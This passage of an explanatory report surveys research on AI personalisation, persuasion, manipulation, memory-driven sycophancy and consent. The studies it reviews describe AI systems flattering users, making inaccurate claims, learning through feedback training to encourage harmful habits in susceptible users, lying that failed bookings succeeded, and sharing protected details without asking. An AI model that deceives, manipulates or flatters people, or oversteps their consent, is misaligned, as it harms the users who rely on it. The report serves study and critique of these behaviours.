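The figure of 0.43 measures only the benefit of knowing about someone in advance, because the models without personal data could still adapt to everything the participant wrote. If a participant said they opposed a policy because of its cost, any of the models could then argue about cost. This kind of adaptation may partly explain why conversations are more persuasive than fixed messages, but a conversation also gives the model time to present more arguments.

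Noels and colleagues report that other experiments have produced conflicting results even about conversations. Argyle and colleagues, for example, found that a six-turn chat changed attitudes no more than a single generic message. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4 responded to people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 21%, and the effect lasted for weeks. But that figure is for the whole conversation, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from using each person's reasons.

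### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive mostly worked by getting them to make more factual claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But many of the added claims were wrong. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The March version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

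The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. In one test, the researchers told a Meta model to make up information, and it became even less accurate but no more persuasive. Models apparently make more mistakes when they produce many claims quickly, and people who hear many claims are more likely to change their minds, whether or not the claims are true.

The researchers also estimated that combining the most effective settings of everything they tested, including personalisation, would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. A campaign that wanted to persuade as many people as possible would therefore gain more from large amounts of partly false information than from personal data on individual voters.

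### Donations, and the cost of a wrong profile

People can report a changed opinion in a survey without giving anything up, so experiments with money are a useful check. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, gave each participant ten cents, which they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short social media post written by a person or by GPT-4.5. Two of the six posts were generic, two were tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and two were tailored to someone with the opposite traits. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man would see two posts written for young, non-religious, left-wing women.

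The wrongly personalised posts are a valuable control. A post written for a particular audience might do better than a generic one only because it is more vivid, in which case it would also do better with the wrong audience.

In the first study, with 658 Americans, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and wrong personalisation reduced donations. Among people who gave anything, the share of donated money going to wrongly personalised posts was 3.8 percentage points smaller than the share going to correctly personalised ones. In the second study, with 642 people, correct personalisation helped. Correctly personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly personalised ones. The gain was worth about a quarter of a cent per personalised post, and it probably came from the match rather than from livelier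 writing, since wrongly personalised posts did no better than generic ones.

It is hard to say how much of this gain was due to AI. Both studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the second used new human posts. This time the writers addressed their personalised appeals to people like themselves, with a prize for the most successful. Better human tailoring could therefore explain the difference between the studies, although the second found no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much personalisation helped. The difference between the studies could also be due to chance.

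The harm from wrong profiles was clearer in people's ratings. In the second study, participants rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly personalised posts 4.93, and its wrongly personalised posts 4.55. Wrong profiles did not significantly lower the ratings of human-written posts, perhaps because people tailored their posts less heavily.

Whether personalisation pays off on average depends on how often the profile is right. If a correct profile gains $G$ over a generic message and a wrong one loses $L$, personalisation helps only if the share of correct profiles is greater than

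$$\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

For donations in the second study, $G$ was 2.6 percentage points and $L$ only 0.1, so even a fairly poor profile would be worth using. Personalisation produced no gain in ratings of GPT-4.5's posts, and any errors would make it worse than a generic message. Caffier and colleagues used profiles that were either right or wrong in nearly every respect, whereas real user models usually get some things right and others wrong. A partly wrong profile would probably do less damage than an opposite one, but the researchers didn't test this.

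### Reading the body during a conversation

An AI system can also adapt to signals that people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 participants whose virtual-reality headsets measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone without mentioning the signals. The researchers revealed the sensing after the second conversation.

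While the sensing was secret, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals (0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

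These are large effects, but they don't show that the chatbot could read people's emotions. The treatment combined the signals with an instruction to adapt, and the chatbot also behaved differently in ways that might be unrelated to the participant. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. A chatbot that asks fewer questions may seem more persuasive to anyone. Researchers could test for this by keeping the instruction but giving the chatbot another person's heart rate.

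After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. The effect on their opinions did not clearly shrink. Since the announcement always came halfway through, the drop in ratings could also be due to fatigue or familiarity. If it was a reaction to the announcement, people may become more critical of an adaptive chatbot without becoming much harder to influence. Even after learning about the sensing, one participant couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it. The experiment had only 24 participants, mostly talking in Mandarin, so it is best treated as a reason to run a larger one.

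### Why the results differ

Some of the results may not conflict at all. An effect of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale is equivalent to less than 0.02 points on the five-point scale in Salvi and colleagues' debates, and their wide confidence interval doesn't exclude an effect of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two groups, an experiment needs roughly

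$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If $\sigma$ is 20 points and $\delta$ is 0.43, that is about 35,000 people per group. Salvi and colleagues had 150 people debating GPT-4 with personal details and 150 debating it without. An experiment of that size can reach significance only if the effect is large or if chance exaggerates it.

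Pooling studies doesn't solve this problem yet. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Only one of the estimates involved personalisation, and it came from Salvi and colleagues' debates.

Tailoring may add little because the best arguments on a political question are the same for most people, so knowing who someone is rarely changes which argument to use. This seems more likely than another possibility, that generic AI messages are already so good that tailoring can't improve them much. Meguellati and colleagues found that AI advertisements written for particular personality traits did about as well as human ones, winning 51.1% of comparisons. In a separate study, AI advertisements that relied on general principles,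 such as citing an authority, won 59.1%. But both studies compared AI with human writers, so they don't show how well a tailored advertisement does against a generic one by the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the effect of generic messages by several points with better instructions and training, so those messages still had room to improve.

The profiles in these experiments were also thin. A model can infer little about what a person thinks from six demographic facts, as the research on digital twins found. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may also have misjudged what members of narrow demographic groups believe, and so tailored its messages to stereotypes. But thin profiles can't be the whole explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models each participant's opinion on the issue under discussion, with reasons, and persuasion still rose by less than a point.

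Tailoring may help less on political topics than on consumer products, because people's tastes differ more than their responses to evidence. That would fit Matz and colleagues' better results with advertisements. But the largest estimate for demographic tailoring, from Salvi and colleagues, comes from debates on political and social issues. Nobody has compared the two kinds of topic using the same model, profiles and measure of persuasion.

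Few of these experiments measured behaviour, and people's ratings of a message are a poor substitute for it. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings can overstate a message's real influence, and in Wei and colleagues' experiment some participants praised the chatbot's arguments without changing their minds. Ratings can also miss an effect. In Caffier and colleagues' second study, personalisation raised donations overall but did not significantly raise persuasiveness ratings for either human or AI posts, and the correlation between ratings and donations was only 0.38.

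Overall, the evidence indicates that giving an AI a short profile of someone before a political conversation makes it slightly more persuasive on average. The evidence for a large effect comes from small experiments or from ratings. Even a small effect could be worthwhile for a company or campaign that already holds the data and can personalise millions of messages for almost nothing.

### A year of conversations

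None of these experiments gave the AI months of history with a user, which assistants with memory now have. The richest profile in Hackenburg and colleagues' study contained one opinion, a written explanation and nine facts. Akbulut and colleagues' trial, in which a chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, lasted only five days.

A long history could help an AI persuade someone in ways that a short profile can't. The woman's assistant might learn which arguments have changed her mind, whose advice she follows, and that she tends to make decisions late at night. It could then wait for a good moment to bring something up. None of the experiments let the AI choose when to raise a subject, and the reward models learned what persuades people in general or people with similar attributes, not what had persuaded a particular person.

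People may also be more willing to listen to an AI they already use. In the experiments, researchers paid people to talk to an AI they had never used. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get someone's attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that few people may volunteer for a long political discussion with a chatbot. An assistant that someone consults every day already has their attention, and perhaps their trust. It would have far more opportunities to make its arguments, even if they were no better than an unfamiliar AI's.

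More data doesn't guarantee more influence, though. Long interviews didn't help Park and colleagues' twins predict people's choices in games with real money. A year of chats also contains outdated facts and wrong inferences, which could make an assistant's appeals suit the person as poorly as some of the charity posts did. Measuring the effect of the history would require giving the same assistant a person's real history, a stranger's, or none, and then tracking what the person does over the following weeks.

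## When does adapting to a user become manipulating the user?

An assistant that has learned that a woman makes decisions late at night could show her an offer at midnight, or it could suggest that she sleep on it. Both responses adapt to the same fact about her. How well they work doesn't settle whether either is manipulation, since honest advice can be effective too. Philosophers disagree about what does settle it, and three invented cases show where they differ:

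- A maths tutor notices that a pupil gives up after two wrong answers in a row. After the second, it gives him an easier problem without telling him why.
- An assistant infers from a woman's messages that she is feeling low, and it picks that moment to offer her the paid version.
- A man tells a companion chatbot, a product meant to serve as a friend, that his colleagues are plotting to get him fired. They aren't, but the chatbot agrees with him, and he comes back to it every evening.

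### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking what was affecting the decision. The weaknesses include biases that most people share, such as following the crowd, and personal ones, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. Unlike manipulation, persuasion offers reasons that the person can weigh, and coercion openly removes the other options. Lying is one form of manipulation, but someone can also manipulate without saying anything false, by exploiting a desire or an emotion.

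The offer to the woman in a low mood fits this definition if somebody designed the assistant to work that way. Susser and colleagues give a similar example. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but didn't deny that it could.

The tutor is not manipulating the pupil, even if the pupil never notices the change, because the change counters his weakness instead of exploiting it. Susser and colleagues apply the same test to nudges, which are changes in how options are presented. A nutrition label is open and helps people think. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice. They add that a manipulative nudge can still be justified if it does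 enough good.

The companion is harder to classify. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists heightening a person's fear among manipulative tactics, but there the manipulator does it to change the person's mind about a choice. If the company only wanted people to like its chatbot, nobody intended to make the man more afraid. Under a definition that requires intention, he has not been manipulated, however much the conversations harm him.

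### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, were interested in exactly this kind of case, where a system manipulates people without its designers meaning it to. They don't offer a single definition. They describe four properties that a definition could use:

- There is an incentive if influencing the person in this way would have increased the system's reward during training.
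- There is intent if the system can be understood as planning, so that it behaves this way because of the effect on some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness, and it doesn't relieve the designers of responsibility.
- The influence is covert to the degree that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- The influence is harmful if the person would have been better off without it.

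Each property is hard to apply. A system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little training to discover the behaviour that the incentive rewards. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in a neural network. Whether a system's influence is covert depends on what the user has to be unaware of, which could be that the system exists, how it chooses its replies, or how its developers trained it. Few users understand how a chatbot was trained, so if that is the test, nearly everything it does is covert.

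Judging whether a system has harmed a user requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. People's beliefs and moods change anyway, often for the better, and deciding which changes are bad requires a value judgement. Some researchers avoid these judgements by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include software that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn, which has to change pupils' beliefs to be useful. Pupils can also ask for that influence.

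### Where the accounts disagree

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that covertness is the wrong test for manipulation. House buyers may know why the estate agent baked cookies before a viewing, and customers know when a website makes it exhausting to cancel a subscription, but he considers both tactics manipulative. He also thinks the test puts the burden on victims, because an influence would stop counting as manipulation once they learned to spot it.

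Klenk's alternative is the indifference criterion. An influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the influencer did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. The criterion can apply to software that has no intentions, because one can ask what function the method serves. In his example, a company's software automatically tests versions of a web page and keeps the one that produces the most sales. If that version uses a deceptive design, the company has manipulated its customers even though nobody planned to trick them.

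The accounts give different answers in all three cases:

| | Hidden influence | Four properties | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor gives an easier problem | No, it corrects a weakness | Incentive and some covertness, but no harm | Only if it chooses problems to keep him on the app, not to help him understand |
| Assistant times an offer to a low mood | Yes, if someone designed it to and she doesn't know | Incentive and covertness; harm depends on whether she regrets it | Yes, even if she knows |
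| Companion agrees with a false fear | No, if nobody intended it | Incentive and harm; intent and covertness are unclear | Yes, if it agrees because agreement keeps him talking |

The disagreement about the second case matters for design. If manipulation has to be hidden, a notice saying "we chose this moment because of your mood" would end the manipulation. Carroll and colleagues lean this way. They suggest that an influence someone knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. On Klenk's account, the notice makes no difference, because the assistant still chose the moment for its effect on sales.

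Some evidence suggests that notices don't protect people from influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned to it. Participants clearly noticed when it adapted to their personal context, but their rankings still moved towards the AI's. Wei and colleagues' participants also remained open to influence after learning that the chatbot was reading their heart rate.

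Klenk's criterion suits AI systems best because there is a record of what a developer rewarded in training, but none of a network's intentions. The criterion is broad, however. It also covers a friend who tells a joke to cheer someone up, since the friend chooses a method for its effect and reveals no reasons. Calling an influence manipulative in this sense therefore doesn't settle how bad it is, which Klenk treats as a separate question.

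### Using the same knowledge to protect someone

Personalisation can also protect a person's autonomy, meaning their ability to run their life for their own reasons. Suppose a woman tells her assistant that she regrets what she buys after midnight, and asks it to hold back offers until morning. To do this, the assistant has to use the same fact about her that a seller would exploit, but she has chosen the influence herself.

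*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) suggests giving users this kind of control more generally. An assistant could tell users when an answer is personalised and what data it used, let them set how far it adapts to their views, and offer an unpersonalised answer for comparison.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, against Susser and colleagues, that a person can be successfully manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who thinks a technology reduces autonomy has to show it by experiment. Claims that personalisation increases autonomy need the same kind of evidence. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) cites research suggesting that personalised writing tools can increase people's autonomy and their sense that the text is theirs, but reports that personalised AI undermined both when people used it to write.

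### How training for approval can single people out

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings usually come from paid annotators, but a company can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from its users.

Suppose 2% of users approve when a chatbot encourages a bad habit, and the rest mostly disapprove. The figures show how often each way of replying earns approval:

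| | Most users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

If the chatbot can't tell users apart, honest advice wins unless more than half of them are susceptible. If it can, the best strategy is to encourage the susceptible ones and advise everyone else honestly. In general, if $p_t$ is the share of users of type $t$ and $r(t,a)$ is the approval that reply $a$ earns from them, the highest possible average approval is

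$$\sum_t p_t \max_a r(t,a).$$

The model can choose the best reply for each type of user separately, so the number of users of that type doesn't affect which reply is best for them. A smaller number only means fewer chances to find that reply during training.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to test whether training a model on user feedback leads it to manipulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, another language model played the users and rated Llama's replies, and the researchers then trained Llama on those ratings.

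At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, and the model developed harmful habits within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence. Users of a booking assistant disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that failed bookings had gone through. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

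The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only some users susceptible. Each conversation began with background about the user, which served as a user model. It implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest appropriately. It did so even when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, so it could distinguish the two groups by other differences.

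The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training data made little difference, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the booking assistant then learned to manipulate users more subtly. Instead of lying about a failed booking, it discouraged them from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

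Standard tests could also miss the problem. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of toxic language and of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Adding safety training improved some models' scores, but those models still behaved harmfully in the therapy conversations.

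All of this happened in simulation. The researchers had set up the susceptible users to reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so, or how consistently. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. More generally, a model usually knows nothing about the annotators who rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on the average annotator. If it trains on ratings from users whose profiles it can see, it can also learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users.

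*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that when Sabour and colleagues gave chatbots hidden objectives without suggesting any tactics, the chatbots could still steer users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. Models can therefore find manipulative methods by themselves, although here the researchers supplied the objectives. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that manipulation can be an unintended by-product of long personalised interaction with social robots. For example, a companion robot that filters the news to suit its owner might gradually isolate them.

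### Does memory make assistants more sycophantic?

The companion that agrees with the man's fear is being sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing about a user makes a model more sycophantic. They had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong each time. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

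Each model answered without any context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had extracted from those conversations:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations, in percentage points | Change with memory profile, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
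| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The memory profiles more than doubled Gemini's rate, but the GPT-5.1 result shows that the effect isn't inevitable.

The increase in sycophancy doesn't seem to come from information about what a particular student wanted to hear. Where the researchers could check, models that inferred a student's personality more accurately were not significantly more sycophantic. Conversations that had nothing to do with any student also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and some models may have treated this as an instruction to be agreeable.

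When Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini explained political issues, the students found the explanations closer to their own views only if the model had correctly inferred those views. For a student whose politics the model inferred very accurately, the estimated shift toward the student's views was 0.40 on a four-point scale for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers built the user profiles with a simple method, so commercial memory features may behave differently.

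*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) identifies a way memory itself can cause the problem. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief and an assistant responds. They then gave a model either the whole conversation or the memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. They asked the model a related question and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer for the one the user's mistake implied.

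GPT-5.2 gave in on 5.7% of moral questions when it had the whole conversation, and on 18.1% to 41.2% when it had memories, depending on the memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with the memory system Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The main cause seems to be that memory systems tend to save what the user said and drop the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake, because the admission was something the user had said. The researchers reduced sycophancy by also saving the assistant's side of the conversation, or by storing a summary of the whole exchange.

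On the moral questions, memories also changed the model's answer to the correct one in 72% to 87% of cases where the user had been right and the model would otherwise have been wrong. The models seem to have treated the memories as evidence, whether or not the memories were true.

Memory can also lead a companion chatbot astray, even if the chatbot isn't rewarded for agreeing with the user. For example, a man says on Monday that his colleagues are plotting against him, and the chatbot explains why this is unlikely. The memory system saves only that his colleagues are plotting against him. On Tuesday he asks whether to confront them, and the chatbot treats the plot as a fact. Pulipaka and colleagues found related failures in which models repeated a belief from memory, flattered the user's self-image, or deferred to expertise the user claimed to have.

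### Five days of relationship advice

In a 992-person trial, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a chatbot that had no personal information with chatbots that used either a survey persona or summaries of earlier sessions. Participants talked about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. Participants felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, reported more intimate conversations, and became more willing to follow its advice. Each session added 0.08 to 0.19 standard deviations to these measures. Repeated use was enough to produce the changes, and participants did not come to feel close to the chatbot any faster when it remembered them.

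The trial also found no evidence of several other expected harms of personalisation. In a task that tested for over-reliance, the personalised groups accepted no more impossible suggestions from the AI than the control group. They didn't feel more regret about sharing information, find the chatbot creepier, or lose confidence in their own abilities. The trial was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

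Personalisation did make some differences, and not all of them were harmful:

- After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The gap later narrowed, especially in the survey group.
- The number of personal details that people disclosed grew faster with memory, although these participants didn't describe their conversations as more intimate.
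- The memory group accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions.
- The control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady.

The first result can't be a reaction to being remembered, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions already told it to personalise, which may explain the difference. The first three results come from exploratory comparisons that the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance. The result for experts was still statistically significant after a correction. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one caused the decline in comfort with human advice.

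An earlier experiment by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues describe, also found that access to past chats had no effect on people's social and emotional health but made them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

These results are reassuring about personalisation by a well-behaved chatbot. During a pilot, the researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations, so they instructed every version not to. They also told it not to guess anything participants hadn't stated, and it had nothing to sell. The results don't show what would happen if a company rewarded its chatbot for keeping people talking.

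### Advertising and engagement

Bogen, who used to work on AI policy at Meta, argues in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that companies have strong reasons to personalize their assistants. Bogen points out that language models are largely interchangeable, so customers can easily leave for a better one. An assistant that knows them gives them a reason to stay, which benefits the company even if it sells no advertising. A company that does sell advertising can also use what it knows to influence what they buy. Google's feature for importing a summary from another assistant makes switching easier, but a summary holds only part of a long history.

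The companies have a reasonable case too. Bogen admits that life would be easier if an AI could see her calendar, her messages and the contents of her fridge. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that training on user feedback can improve people's experience and fit answers to individual preferences, which annotators can't know. Satisfied users are also good for business, so a company's interests often coincide with its users' interests.

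If OpenAI keeps its promise that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, the assistant won't recommend a product because someone paid for it. But the promise doesn't cover when advertisements appear. Showing someone an advertisement when she is feeling low could exploit her mood without changing the answer, so preventing that requires a separate rule about timing.

Rewarding a system for long-term satisfaction instead of the next click may not prevent manipulation. Social media platforms have considered this approach, partly to reduce clickbait, according to Carroll and colleagues, who warn that it also gives a system more time to change the user, since addiction takes more than one step to develop. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether using more steps makes manipulation worse.

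Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people directly. A service could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The man who returns to his companion chatbot every evening is a success by most measures of engagement. But if the company had asked him at the start whether he wanted to become more afraid of his colleagues, he would presumably have said no. After months of the chatbot agreeing with him, he might say it had helped him see the truth, so the company needs to ask before the conversations begin.

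## What consent is owed to a person who is modelled?

Asking a man in advance whether he wants a chatbot to change him is a way of seeking his consent. Consent can turn an intrusion into a service: a woman who asks her assistant to learn her habits has invited something she would resent from a stranger. But clicking "agree" doesn't always amount to valid consent. Medicine and research ethics generally require five things:

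- Information: the company has told her what it will collect, infer and do.
- Understanding: she grasps what this means for her.
- Voluntariness: she can refuse without pressure or an unreasonable penalty.
- Specificity: she agrees to particular uses, not to whatever the company thinks of later.
- Withdrawal: she can change her mind, and the company then stops.

### A profile that keeps growing

These conditions suit a blood test, because the doctor knows beforehand what the laboratory will measure. An assistant's memory is less predictable. When the woman switched it on, the company could have told her that the assistant would read her chats and calendar, but not that a cover letter and a blocked-out Thursday would together reveal a job interview. At most, it could have named the kinds of inference the assistant might make, such as inferences about health or employment, and said who could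 use them.

Even a complete notice might not help a user understand what she is consenting to. Someone who lets an assistant remember the restaurants she visits may not realise that repeatedly choosing places without stairs suggests she has trouble walking. She would probably learn more from seeing a few inferences about herself after a month of use than from reading a long policy on the first day.

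If she refuses memory, she also loses a useful service, but not every loss makes consent involuntary. An assistant that doesn't store her diet can't recall it, so having to repeat it is a consequence of her choice. If the company also took web search away from people who refused memory, that would be a penalty, because web search doesn't need her history. Refusing also becomes harder over time, because switching memory off after a year means losing the help that a year of stored history provides. Her decision to keep memory is therefore less free than her decision to try it.

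It is difficult to make consent specific because one fact has many uses. A user might mention her knee to find a physiotherapist, but consent to use the remark "to improve your experience" could be interpreted to cover showing her an advertisement for a clinic. Being able to withdraw consent could make up for some of this, since she can reject an inference she didn't foresee, but only if she can find it. Deleting her original remark may not delete what the system inferred from it, and a learned vector doesn't store that inference as a separate entry she can delete.

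A single agreement at sign-up therefore can't meet all five conditions for a profile that grows by itself. The company could ask again when it wants to use her information in a new way. Or it could follow the example of biobanks, which store tissue samples for future research. Many ask donors for broad consent to a type of research and have a committee review each new project. Broad consent is less specific, so it depends on a reviewer who is independent of whoever wants the data.

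### When to ask

| Form of consent | What the user does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Switches the feature on | Silence doesn't count as agreement | One choice covers everything that follows |
| Opt-out | Switches the feature off | People get help without any setting up | People who never noticed the setting count as agreeing |
| At the moment of saving | Approves each new entry | The user can see the fact and where it came from | Frequent questions |
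| By purpose | Allows a fact for some uses only | Can separate dinner plans from advertising | Purposes overlap, and the system has to obey the limits |

Companies already mix opt-in and opt-out consent. Gemini's connections to Gmail and Photos are opt-in, for example, while its use of past chats was opt-out when that feature launched in Canada.

If ChatGPT asked for consent each time it saved a memory, it would ask about once every 11 prompts, at the rate Dash and colleagues found in conversations with at least one saved memory. That would soon become a nuisance, and people would probably start approving without reading. If it could reliably recognise the 7% of entries with specially protected information and asked only about those, it would interrupt about once every 160 prompts. Asking at the moment of saving wouldn't work for a profile synthesised from months of conversation, because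 there is no single moment when it is saved.

A sensible policy would require users to opt in to the memory as a whole, require separate permission for advertising and other secondary uses, and have the assistant ask each time before it stores or shares something sensitive.

### What users accept, and whether agents ask

An experiment with 450 Americans supports asking selectively. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), participants supplied real information about themselves, including things they didn't want certain people to know. An agent then spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. It had access to all of the information, only the parts the participant hadn't marked as sensitive, or none.

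Among participants who approved every message, withholding only the sensitive items from the agent reduced privacy concern about two thirds as much as withholding everything did, and it raised willingness to use the agent at least as much. People seem to object less to personalisation itself than to an agent that ignores the limits they set.

The researchers also varied how much control participants had over the messages. Some approved every message, some could only watch, and some had to approve a message only when a second model detected sensitive information in it. When the agent had full access to their information, people in this last group were less worried and trusted it more than those who approved everything. They also felt more in control and were better at spotting leaks. Approving every message may have dulled people's attention. The study lasted only about 15 minutes, so it can't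 show what people would tolerate after months.

Agents often share personal details without asking, even when the user has told them to ask first. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 openly available models on bookings for invented users. Each user had told the agent to share only what the service needed and to ask before sharing two named details, such as a passport number. In 22% of ordinary bookings, the agent submitted one of these details without asking. Asking was required in only 43% of the test situations, so the agents failed to ask in roughly half of the cases where they should have.

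In nearly all of these violations, the service needed the detail, and the agent treated that need as permission to share it. The agents also gave away unnecessary details when a website invited them to. Adding two "recommended" fields to a form raised the share of bookings that included such details from 2.4% to 58%.

The most successful model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, broke the consent rule in only 2% of bookings and asked almost no unnecessary questions. Models that served their users better generally asked fewer unnecessary questions, so respecting consent doesn't have to be tiresome. A simple rule-based program asked exactly the required questions and succeeded every time. Developers could use ordinary software to withhold a protected detail until the user approves, instead of relying on a language model to follow the rule. Liu's simulated users always answered correctly and never got tired,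 and the test didn't include the leading commercial models.

### Agreeing to be simulated

Park and colleagues developed the most careful consent procedure for digital twins, working with their university's ethics board for more than six months. They told participants that the data would help build AI models that simulate how each participant might behave or answer survey questions. They said they would replace names with pseudonyms, but warned that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that personal details could still get out. Participants received $60 for the interview and first surveys, and $30 for the second round.

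Other academics can apply for the de-identified answers to surveys and games. The researchers haven't released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and say they will never use them commercially. The commercial limit matters because some of the researchers later founded a company, Simile. Stanford University holds the data, and the consent terms allow its use only for academic research.

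Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years the researchers will try to honour requests to remove data. Deleting a person's data ends most of the twins, because they consist of a transcript or survey answers placed in a language model's context. But the fine-tuned model has also learned from participants' answers, and removing one person's influence from it would mean retraining it.

The procedure also dealt with inferences that nobody could list in advance. The researchers later ran the participants' 2024 interviews through Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't exist when the interviews took place. They had warned participants in the consent form that models might become more powerful and infer more. They also promised to tell participants about significant changes affecting their privacy and to reassess the risks. This combination of broad consent and a continuing duty suits a growing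 profile much better than a settings page does. It would be harder to apply to a billion users than to a thousand paid volunteers, but a company could still promise a fixed purpose, a single custodian and notice of new capabilities.

### Friends, relatives and colleagues

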